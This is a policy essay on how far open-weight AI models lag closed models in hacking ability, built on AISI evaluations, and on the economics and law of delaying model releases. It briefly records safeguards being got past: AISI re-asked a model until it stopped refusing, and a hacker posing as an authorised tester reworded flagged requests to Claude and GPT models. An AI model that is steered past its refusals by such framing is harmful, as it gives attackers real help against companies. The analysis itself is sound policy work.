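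The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more or less. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

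### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company published its weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on Lee and Brumley's V8 test, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Kimi K3 never got as far as running its own code, while the American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

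Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, only a little over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

The lag for Kimi K3 therefore depends on the measure. It averaged 17 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. The lag is shorter when counted from the first finished attack. Kimi K3 had not caught up with April's closed models on complete V8 exploits.

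Its successor caught up with much more. In December 2026, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, the first open-weight model to reach that level. The new networks have better protection than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details of AISI's results:

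| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: small company with antivirus on every machine; the attacker starts inside | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Finished 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced: the attacker starts outside with only a vulnerable website to target | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy: no known weaknesses | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

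Each successful Kimi K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. If failed runs cost about the same, each success cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version, including the failed attempts. The model didn't refuse anything, so AISI had no safeguards to remove.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the two models are equal, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The networks again had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and AISI did not test exploit building. But the result shows that a model anyone can download can sometimes take over a small company network that follows basic security guidance.

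OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra models broke into Zero Energy in every run they completed, although a security review had found no way in. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027. If AISI is right, organisations with well-secured networks have some months, perhaps a year, to prepare for attackers with this ability.

### Why the estimates differ

For general ability, the lag is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models from 2024 to 2026 on one scale. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. That count grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out. The ability itself stayed closed for only 64 days, until Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November.

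These are the main estimates for 2026, measured at release:

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI's older networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |
| AISI's new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4½ months |
| Raschka's general measure | Kimi K3 | Not named | 95 days |
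| Raschka's general measure | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Raschka's general measure | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |

One reason for the differences is that a model can catch up in some skills before others. At its launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Yet of the two, only GPT-6 Astra could break into Zero Energy. Anyone judging the danger of hacking by the general index would have thought the lag had vanished.

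The estimated lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka counts only publicly available ones, while AISI also tests models that only selected customers can use, and switches off their safeguards. Even AISI's latest figure may be too low, because it compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 rather than Mythos Preview, which was two months older and only slightly weaker at hacking. If Mythos Preview would have done as well on the new networks, the lag was nearly seven months.

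Measuring the lag from a model's release date leaves out the time when only the developer's own staff had the ability. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it. Counting from first use makes the lag longer, but outside defenders can't use those extra weeks to prepare because they don't know the model exists.

For hacking, five months is a reasonable working figure, with a plausible range of about three to seven.

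### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between an ability appearing in frontier models and in widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner proposes using the buffer to strengthen society's defences instead of trying to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands indefinitely.

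The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the number of calculations per dollar on AI chips doubled roughly every two years between 2006 and 2021. In image recognition, the calculations needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If both rates applied to a model that cost $100 million to train, an equally good one would cost about $28 million a year later, $8 million after two years and $2 million after three.

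The same progress lets more people afford the old level of performance and lets the richest developers reach a higher one. Dangerous abilities therefore usually appear first at a few large companies. Pilz and colleagues call the time before these abilities reach malicious users the "critical period", and warn that publishing the weights ends it at once. A group that could never afford even $2 million can then have the model for the cost of running it.

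Toner concludes that governments can realistically control the frontier, because training the best model takes an enormous computing cluster, but can't control a fixed level of ability for long. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable partly because uranium is a physical bottleneck.

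Governments can give defenders more time by delaying the spread of an ability, for example by asking developers to hold back the weights of their strongest models for some months. They can also forecast the ability earlier. If a forecast comes four months before the first closed model has the ability, and others have it five months after that model, defenders get nine months.

Toner admits that even this may not be enough if AI advances very fast. Better techniques could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Toner also does not expect adaptation to help much if the danger comes from the AI systems themselves rather than from people misusing them.

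### How much can defenders do in five months?

AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes a framework with three kinds of adaptation: avoiding harmful use of a model, defending against that use, and remedying the damage. Against AI-assisted hacking, police can pursue the criminals, software companies can repair flaws, and hospitals can keep offline backups so they can restore records without paying a ransom.

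Defenders can do much of this within months. An organisation can require a second proof of identity at login or split its network into separate parts without waiting for new technology. The slowest part is usually getting users to act. When WannaCry struck, many organisations still hadn't installed an important fix released 59 days earlier.

Biological defences take much longer. Toner suggests a universal flu vaccine and drugs that work against many viruses, but researchers have pursued both for decades. Even the Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year, and factories then needed many more months to supply the world. Pilz and colleagues point out that a more capable AI system for predicting how proteins behave may still fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker system helped design. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that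 AI may increase it.

Some biological measures are quicker. Governments can stockpile masks, and companies that make DNA to order can check customers and screen for dangerous sequences. These measures don't depend on which model an attacker has, so governments and companies can take them before any model is dangerous. A five-month lag gives defenders useful time to fix software, but most of the preparation for biological threats has to happen before the first dangerous model exists.

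### Project Glasswing as a head start

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use the time before others have the same ability. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview to a group of large technology companies and over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wrote that similar abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely", and wanted defenders to find software flaws first.

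By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic reported that the bottleneck was now checking flaws, telling the software's maintainers and writing fixes, rather than finding the flaws. According to an article reposted on longform.social, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic planned to report another 827. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. The Cloud Security Alliance, which seems to count flaws of every severity, gives a figure of 97 fixed out of 1,596 reported.

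These figures are early, since the project was only 45 days old and maintainers commonly get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. But at the rate of those 45 days, maintainers would need more than two years to repair all 1,357 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported or planned to report. They would have to work several times faster to finish within the open-weight lag, and users would then have to install the repairs.

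Outsiders can't easily check how much the project has achieved. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the figures "fishy" and objected that Anthropic would not release details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. The security company VulnCheck reviewed the project's public ledger after five months and found many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, so its dates do not show when results became public. VulnCheck still considers AI tools extremely valuable for finding flaws.

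How long the head start lasts depends on the attacker. Within a month of Mythos' launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported, although OpenAI could still monitor its users. People without access to any closed model had to wait until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, almost seven months after the launch.

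*Expanding Project Glasswing* describes Anthropic's response to the repair problem, a gradual move from finding flaws to helping people report them, fix them and install the fixes. The company also added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, a tiny fraction of the millions that it says need to adapt.

### What attackers already do with AI

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities from criminals.

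Uren's main example, however, involved closed models. A young man in Ethiopia broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Researchers obtained his files from a computer he had taken over. He told the models that he was doing an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got the help he wanted by rewording the request.

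Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model running on his own machine, and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". That conclusion is too strong, because the case shows that safeguards did little against a routine attacker in early 2026 but doesn't show that a delay is useless for the stronger abilities that followed. The case does support Uren's main recommendation to put more effort into securing government and company networks.

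### The case for openness

Delaying open releases has costs, because people use open-weight models for much more than hacking. Some work by AISI's own Model Transparency team depends on access to weights. A company that runs a model on its own machines keeps its data private and knows that nobody else can change or discontinue the model. Cyber-defenders saw why this matters in June, when the US government's order cut them off from Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

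Openness also creates competition. Moonshot charged half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5, and other companies can host the published weights and undercut Moonshot. Bengio and colleagues add that communities with few resources could miss out on AI's benefits if they had to build their own models.

Many supporters of open weights care most about power. When a new ability needs more computing than most developers can afford, Pilz and colleagues expect the largest companies to have it almost to themselves for a while, and some could use that time to lock in customers. If only a few companies and governments control the strongest models, they can decide who may use them and for what. Open weights take away only some of that control, because very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and any of them can stop releasing weights.

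Of the benefits of open release, defence is the most directly relevant to hacking. Project Glasswing reached about 200 organisations, and everyone else had to use what was available. Uren notes that security researchers are getting better at finding flaws with open-weight models, even when those models are weaker than the best closed ones. A small software project can run such a model on its own code without asking permission. But attackers get the model on the same day, so open release helps defence most when flaws are quick to repair, and least for old equipment that nobody updates.

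Several of these benefits don't depend on having the latest model. A hospital that wants to keep its records private can use one that is six months old, and so can many researchers. The case for immediate release is stronger for competition, where a six-month delay can determine who gets the customers, and for defenders who can't access a closed model.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the danger it adds to what already exists. If an attacker can already download an equally good model, that risk is close to zero, and forbidding the release would sacrifice its benefits for almost no gain in safety. Considering marginal risk also keeps people from blaming a model for information that anyone could find with a search engine.

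Whether a new model adds an ability that others lack can depend on the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro seemed to add nothing on Moonshot's exploit test, where DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had already scored higher. But it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, so it did add something there. A developer allowed to choose the test can probably find one on which its model is not the best.

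Bengio and colleagues reply, as do Wallace and colleagues, that small increases add up. If a regulator allows any release that raises the yearly risk of a major attack by no more than 10% compared with the models already public, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten such releases could make the risk 2.6 times as high, and twenty could make it 6.7 times as high, without anyone having to justify the total increase.

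The problem is worse when two developers have similar models. If both plan to publish in the same week, each can argue that its release adds no risk because the other's is coming anyway. Both arguments may be correct, but the two releases together cause the whole increase in risk.

A regulator could instead compare every release with the risk on a fixed date and limit the total. This is hard because nobody can yet measure that risk well. The baseline also changes as defenders adapt, so the marginal risk of a release depends on what they did before it. An ability that is dangerous in April may add little risk by November if software companies have repaired most of the flaws it can find.

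## Whether to regulate early or wait for evidence

Because the risk of a release changes from month to month, governments have to decide when to act as well as what to require. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why the timing is hard, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies have invested in it, people depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) mentions nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of technology and the industry had trouble switching to alternatives that might have been safer or more efficient.

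The second half of the dilemma is especially severe for open-weight models because regulators can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes are easy to correct. That counts against both publishing an untested model and passing a law that would be hard to repeal.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Two papers put this advice into mathematical form. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it untouched. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, discussed a planned ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forests. Both found that when one choice is irreversible and better information will arrive later, the reversible choice is worth more than its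 average payoff suggests. Economists call this extra worth option value.

An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to AI. A developer wants to publish a model's weights, and a regulator can allow it now or make the developer wait one period. Publication brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it also does harm of 75 in each period, so the expected harm is 7.5 per period.

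| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now, with no recall | 20 − 15 | 5 |
| Publish now, and recall the model after one period if it proves dangerous | 10 − 7.5 + 9 | 11.5 |
| Wait one period while tests reveal the truth, then publish only if the model is safe | 90% × 10 | 9 |
| Wait one period, learn nothing, then publish | 10 − 7.5 | 2.5 |

A regulator who looked only at averages would expect a gain of 2.5 in each period and allow publication at once. Henry showed that this shortcut leads to too many irreversible decisions, even for someone who is risk-neutral. Waiting is worth 9 with perfect tests and 2.5 without them, so the information adds 6.5.

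If the developer could recall the model and the harm were below 100 a period, publishing at once would be better than waiting even for perfect tests, because the benefits would start earlier and the harm would stop after one period. Above 100, the expected harm in the first period would outweigh the benefits, so testing first would be better.

The original result covers all-or-nothing choices, and publishing a model's weights is close to one. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people strongly prefer steady consumption over time.

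### When tests miss some of the danger

Real tests are imperfect. If they catch only a share d of dangerous models, then

value of waiting = 9 − 6.5 × (1 − d) = 2.5 + 6.5d

The 6.5 is the 10% chance of danger multiplied by the net loss of 65 from publishing a dangerous model for one period. Publishing now is worth 5, so waiting is better only if d is above about 0.38. If the tests also wrongly block one safe model in ten, d has to be above 0.52.

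The irreversibility of release is a reason to delay it only if someone can learn about the danger without releasing the model. The other main premise of the argument for early rules, that dangerous abilities appear suddenly, is in tension with this because it makes such learning harder. Tests on earlier models may give no warning of a sudden new ability. Tests on the finished model can still find it, as they did with Mythos Preview, but may miss an ability that appears only after release.

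The required d also depends on how long the model stays in use. If the benefits and the possible harm both last ten periods instead of two, waiting one period is worthwhile when the tests catch just over 4% of dangerous models, so even weak tests can justify a short delay. But better models replace frontier models within months, so a delay that looks short to a legislature may take up much of a model's useful life.

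The example also assumes that nobody else publishes an equally dangerous model. If a rival will publish one in the second period anyway, waiting gives up a net gain of 2.5 in the first period without preventing the harm in the second. Delay then makes sense only if the rule also covers the rival, or if defenders use the extra time to prepare.

### Learning by waiting or through use

Economists who study when to adopt a risky technology reach different answers, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn of the danger.

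Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about a technology's risks as time passes, regardless of how many people use it. In their model, each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If disaster strikes, some industries can't switch back. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated risk, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

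In one illustration, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes an average of 20 years to appear. After 20 years without one, the chance is still about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. A more promising technology thus deserves more caution, because its misuse does more damage. Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less relative to the large later benefits.

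These long delays result mainly from slow learning. If a coming disaster took an average of 2 years to appear instead of 20, the same formula with the smaller growth advantage would give full adoption in about 12 years. Acemoglu and Lensman made their assumption about learning mostly for simplicity, and acknowledge that early use might speed up learning or increase the risk.

Gans assumes the opposite, that people can discover harm only through use and are more likely to discover it as use widens. This is plausible for harms that depend on how people respond. A laboratory test can't easily show whether chatbots make students less motivated over several years. In such cases, according to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* (Economic Policy), the precautionary argument "is turned on its head", because faster adoption brings both the benefits and the evidence sooner.

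Gans compares how the chance to learn affects early adoption in each case. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to outweigh the harm.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists don't change |

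Pessimists may adopt a technology faster because they would otherwise not adopt it at all, and a small trial could show them that they were wrong. But developers cannot run a small trial of publishing a model's weights. The nearest equivalent is to offer the model through the developer's own service first and publish the weights later if nothing goes wrong.

In the worked example, let v be the chance that one period of closed use reveals a danger if there is one. If closed use brings the same benefits and harms as publication, it is worth 5 + 6.5v, because the developer can withdraw the model. Waiting for tests is better only if d exceeds v by more than 0.38, so the tests would have to be much more likely than closed use to reveal the danger. Closed use is therefore a good way to learn about moderate harms. It shows less about what attackers could do with the weights, because the developer's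 safeguards may block the misuse that would reveal the danger.

Both models also treat a quiet period as reassuring. How reassuring it should be depends on v:

chance of danger after a quiet period = 0.1 × (1 − v) ÷ (1 − 0.1v)

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If there was a 90% probability that any danger would have become visible in use, a period without incidents lowers that chance to about 1%. If the probability was only 10%, the chance falls only to about 9%. An attack chain that keeps failing at its last step is closer to the second case. Sudden capability therefore makes it harder to learn about danger from use, as well as from testing.

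Gans was writing mainly about job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which resemble problems that earlier technologies caused. If regulators relied on the use of AI to learn about the risk of an engineered pandemic, they would have to wait until one happened.

### Speed limits, risk ceilings and deadlines

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology. It may know more than the regulator, and it either gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure. The key assumption is that the company can scale the technology up but never back down.

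Economists have proved that an "adaptive speed limit" gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company knows. The regulator caps how far the company may have progressed by each date, and revises the cap as evidence arrives. The company faces no tax or penalty below the cap, because a company biased towards going ahead will hold back only if it sees a strong reason to, and society would then want it to hold back too. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, combined a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experimentation.

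A limit on how fast use can grow works best when access can expand in steps, for example from a few vetted testers to all paying customers. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone access at once, so the limit has to apply before publication. Small steps also help less if the danger begins at a threshold, because the step that crosses it may cause the damage before anyone knows the threshold is there.

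A 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge it premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. This is good evidence that a pause would have had drawbacks, but it doesn't show whether the call was reasonable in 2023. In the worked example, nine models in ten are safe, so most delays will look unnecessary afterwards even if delaying was the right decision.

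A delay can also reduce danger if people use the time to make models safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a government can promise to cap both the monthly risk of losing control of AI and how far its leading developer falls behind schedule. The key assumption is that the regulator knows the minimum productivity of future safety research.

The illustration uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. The government can add up to 12 months before a rival catches up. By the end, the unprotected model is about 57 times as risky as the ceiling permits, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all the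 developer's computing power, so the research takes about 17 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed here, it takes longer than the 30 months available, and no policy can both keep risk under the ceiling and stay ahead of the rival.

Gan finds one policy that can keep both if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The developer does only safety research for a year, then resumes development while putting all its spare computing power into safety. At that minimum, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. These figures are judgments, not estimates, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, a permanent cut in the developer's research effort would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because dangerous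 models would be in use for longer.

### Rules can be hard to reverse too

The strongest economic argument for waiting uses the same logic as the argument for delaying release. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, a 1990 paper by the economist Robert Pindyck, explains that a firm that can't recover an investment has reason to wait for more information before making it. Pindyck and Avinash Dixit developed this argument in their influential book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Regulation also has sunk costs. If a legislature repeals a rule after five years, companies can't recover the money they spent complying with it or the research they abandoned.

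Uncertainty can be a reason to wait or to act early, depending on what is uncertain. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) models a government deciding when to make a one-time, permanent cut in pollution. The policy's sunk cost is a reason to wait, and the lasting damage from pollution is a reason to act early. Larger random swings in the cost of pollution lead the government to act later on average. But if it doesn't know whether that cost is rising or falling, a steeper possible trend in either direction leads it to act earlier.

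The worked example shows how the two kinds of irreversibility interact. In it, a rule would prevent the harm without reducing the benefits, but has an unrecoverable set-up cost. If a later rule could still stop the harm in the second period, the government should act at once only if the set-up cost is below about 8.3. Above that, it should wait and pay only if harm appears. If the weights are already public by the second period and a later rule can't help, acting at once is worthwhile at any cost up to 15. Irreversible release therefore justifies spending more on an early rule, up to a limit.

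Even the prospect of a rule can discourage innovation. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. The patent count doesn't separate useful implants from harmful ones, but the missing implants probably included some useful ones. Delaying a useful treatment can also do irreversible harm, because patients may die before it is approved.

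Legislators can reduce these drawbacks by giving a rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they renew it. They can also start with requirements that are easy to repeal, such as a duty to report serious incidents. A licensing system is harder to repeal because it needs an agency and may protect established companies that then lobby to keep it.

### Rules that aim at the wrong thing

A government that acts early may also misjudge what to regulate. A rule that required tests only at launch would have missed the improved second version of Mythos Preview. A government that judged unlearning methods by the released model could have favoured RMU, which was easy to undo. A rule based on training computation misses a larger number of dangerous models each year as training becomes more efficient. Researchers discovered some of these problems only in 2026, so a government that waited could have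 written better rules.

This objection is weaker against rules whose main purpose is to produce information. In the worked example, the value of waiting rises by 0.65 for every additional ten percentage points of dangerous models that tests catch. Better tests also help developers of safe models, since a regulator can let those models through sooner. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly argues for small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them. But even these rules can go wrong if they make testers concentrate on the wrong abilities.

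A government could also shorten the time it needs to respond. Gans discusses a proposal by Hadfield and Clark for private regulators that the government would license and judge by their results. These regulators might adapt faster than a legislature, but the companies they oversee could gain too much influence over them. Faster regulation would make it safer to wait, at least for closed models.

### The precautionary principle

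The worked example has so far used a known probability of danger, but nobody has a reliable figure for a catastrophe that has never happened. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a weak version of the principle, because the measures still have to be worth their cost. Strong versions forbid an activity until its supporters have proved it safe.

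The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that a strong version of the precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids every option, including regulation. Publishing a model that is good at hacking may help criminals, but forbidding publication may deprive defenders of the same tool and concentrate power over AI in a few companies and governments. Neither choice is provably safe, so the principle seems to give an answer only to people who ignore the risks of one of them.

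One reply is that some mistakes are easier to correct than others. Sunstein proposed a narrower principle in 2006, that society should be willing to pay extra to avoid irreversible harm and keep its options open. A regulator who delays a safe model for six months can then allow its release, but one who allows a dangerous model to be published can't take it back. This reply supports temporary delays much better than permanent bans, because a long ban gives the companies and governments that control the strongest models time to entrench their power.

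The size of the possible harm matters too. In the worked example, publishing at once is better than never publishing if the chance of danger is below about 13%. If the harm were a hundred times as large, the limit would be about 0.13%. Nobody can reliably distinguish a 0.1% chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 0.2% chance, so a regulator can't decide such a case by calculation and has good reason to accept the drawbacks of a delay that would improve the evidence. If the worst plausible outcome is more fraud that banks could refund, rough probabilities are good enough, and publishing at once may well be the better choice.

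## Laws and commitments meant to act before release

A rule meant to prevent harm from published weights has to take effect before the developer uploads the file. A rule against theft has to take effect even earlier, because a thief can copy the weights while only the developer's own staff are using the model. Governments and companies rely on six main instruments:

| Instrument | Trigger | Acts before the weights are public? | Examples and their state in December 2026 |
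|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | Number of calculations used in training | Yes | EU AI Act and California's SB 53, both in force; New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
| Capability threshold | A test result | Yes, if the test finds the ability | Anthropic's safety policy, voluntary and weaker since February |
| Pre-release testing | A planned release | Yes, for the models it covers | US government review, voluntary; reportedly exempts open-weight models |
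| Staged release | Each widening of access | Yes, if publication is the last stage | Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, by company choice |
| Export control | Transfer to foreigners | Only if publication needs a licence | US rules, which exempt published software; China's list, still a draft |
| Liability | Harm | No, though the prospect of paying may deter | EU Product Liability Directive, due in national law by 9 December |

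### Thresholds based on training computation

Before starting a training run, a developer can estimate how many calculations it will need. A compute threshold can therefore apply even when nobody can predict what the model will be able to do, which makes it useful against sudden jumps in capability.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold, which may be before training ends. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls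 Shake the Foundations* (2026).

The Act partly exempts open-source models. A developer who publishes a model under a free licence doesn't have to write the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and business customers, since outsiders can inspect much of the model themselves. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, because letting people inspect a dangerous ability doesn't reduce it. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially valuable for models that a developer plans to make open-source, since compliance may be harder to achieve after release. EU lawmakers thus took irreversibility into account, but they also gave the Commission power to order a model's recall, which for a published model would do little more than remove the official download.

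California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act will impose broadly similar duties. Neither law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Under California's law, a developer could accurately report a danger and still publish the weights, unless its own framework ruled that out.

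Both state laws face federal opposition. President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI rules set up a litigation task force in the Justice Department, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

Compute thresholds don't account for capabilities a model gains after training. AISI found that a larger token limit alone can make a model much better at hacking. The thresholds also miss most fine-tuning by other people. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

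The thresholds also become less useful as training gets more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a model that needed 10²⁶ calculations can be matched with 10²⁵ about 27 months later. Lowering the threshold would cover the newer model, along with many harmless ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate models below its threshold.

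### Capability thresholds and company promises

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model shows a certain ability, it will add certain protections before going further. This targets the danger more directly than counting calculations does, but it depends on tests that may miss the ability and on the developer keeping its promise when doing so becomes expensive.

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. The company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November cited this decision as one reason for calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing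 winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

Anthropic's argument has some force for training, where a developer that stops may lose its influence over the field. It is much weaker for publishing weights, because a developer that keeps its weights private can still do research and sell access.

Other companies' promises are also conditional or incomplete. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. They add that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

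Z.ai, which makes some of the strongest open-weight models, helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues. The framework distinguishes "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, from "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for more protection. It leaves out the danger of losing control of AI because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. The framework is guidance for developers and does not commit Z.ai to withholding any particular model.

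If no company will pause alone, companies could agree to pause together, or governments could make them. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed binding pre-release tests and government power to block unsafe releases. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this a reversal of the company's long-standing position.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

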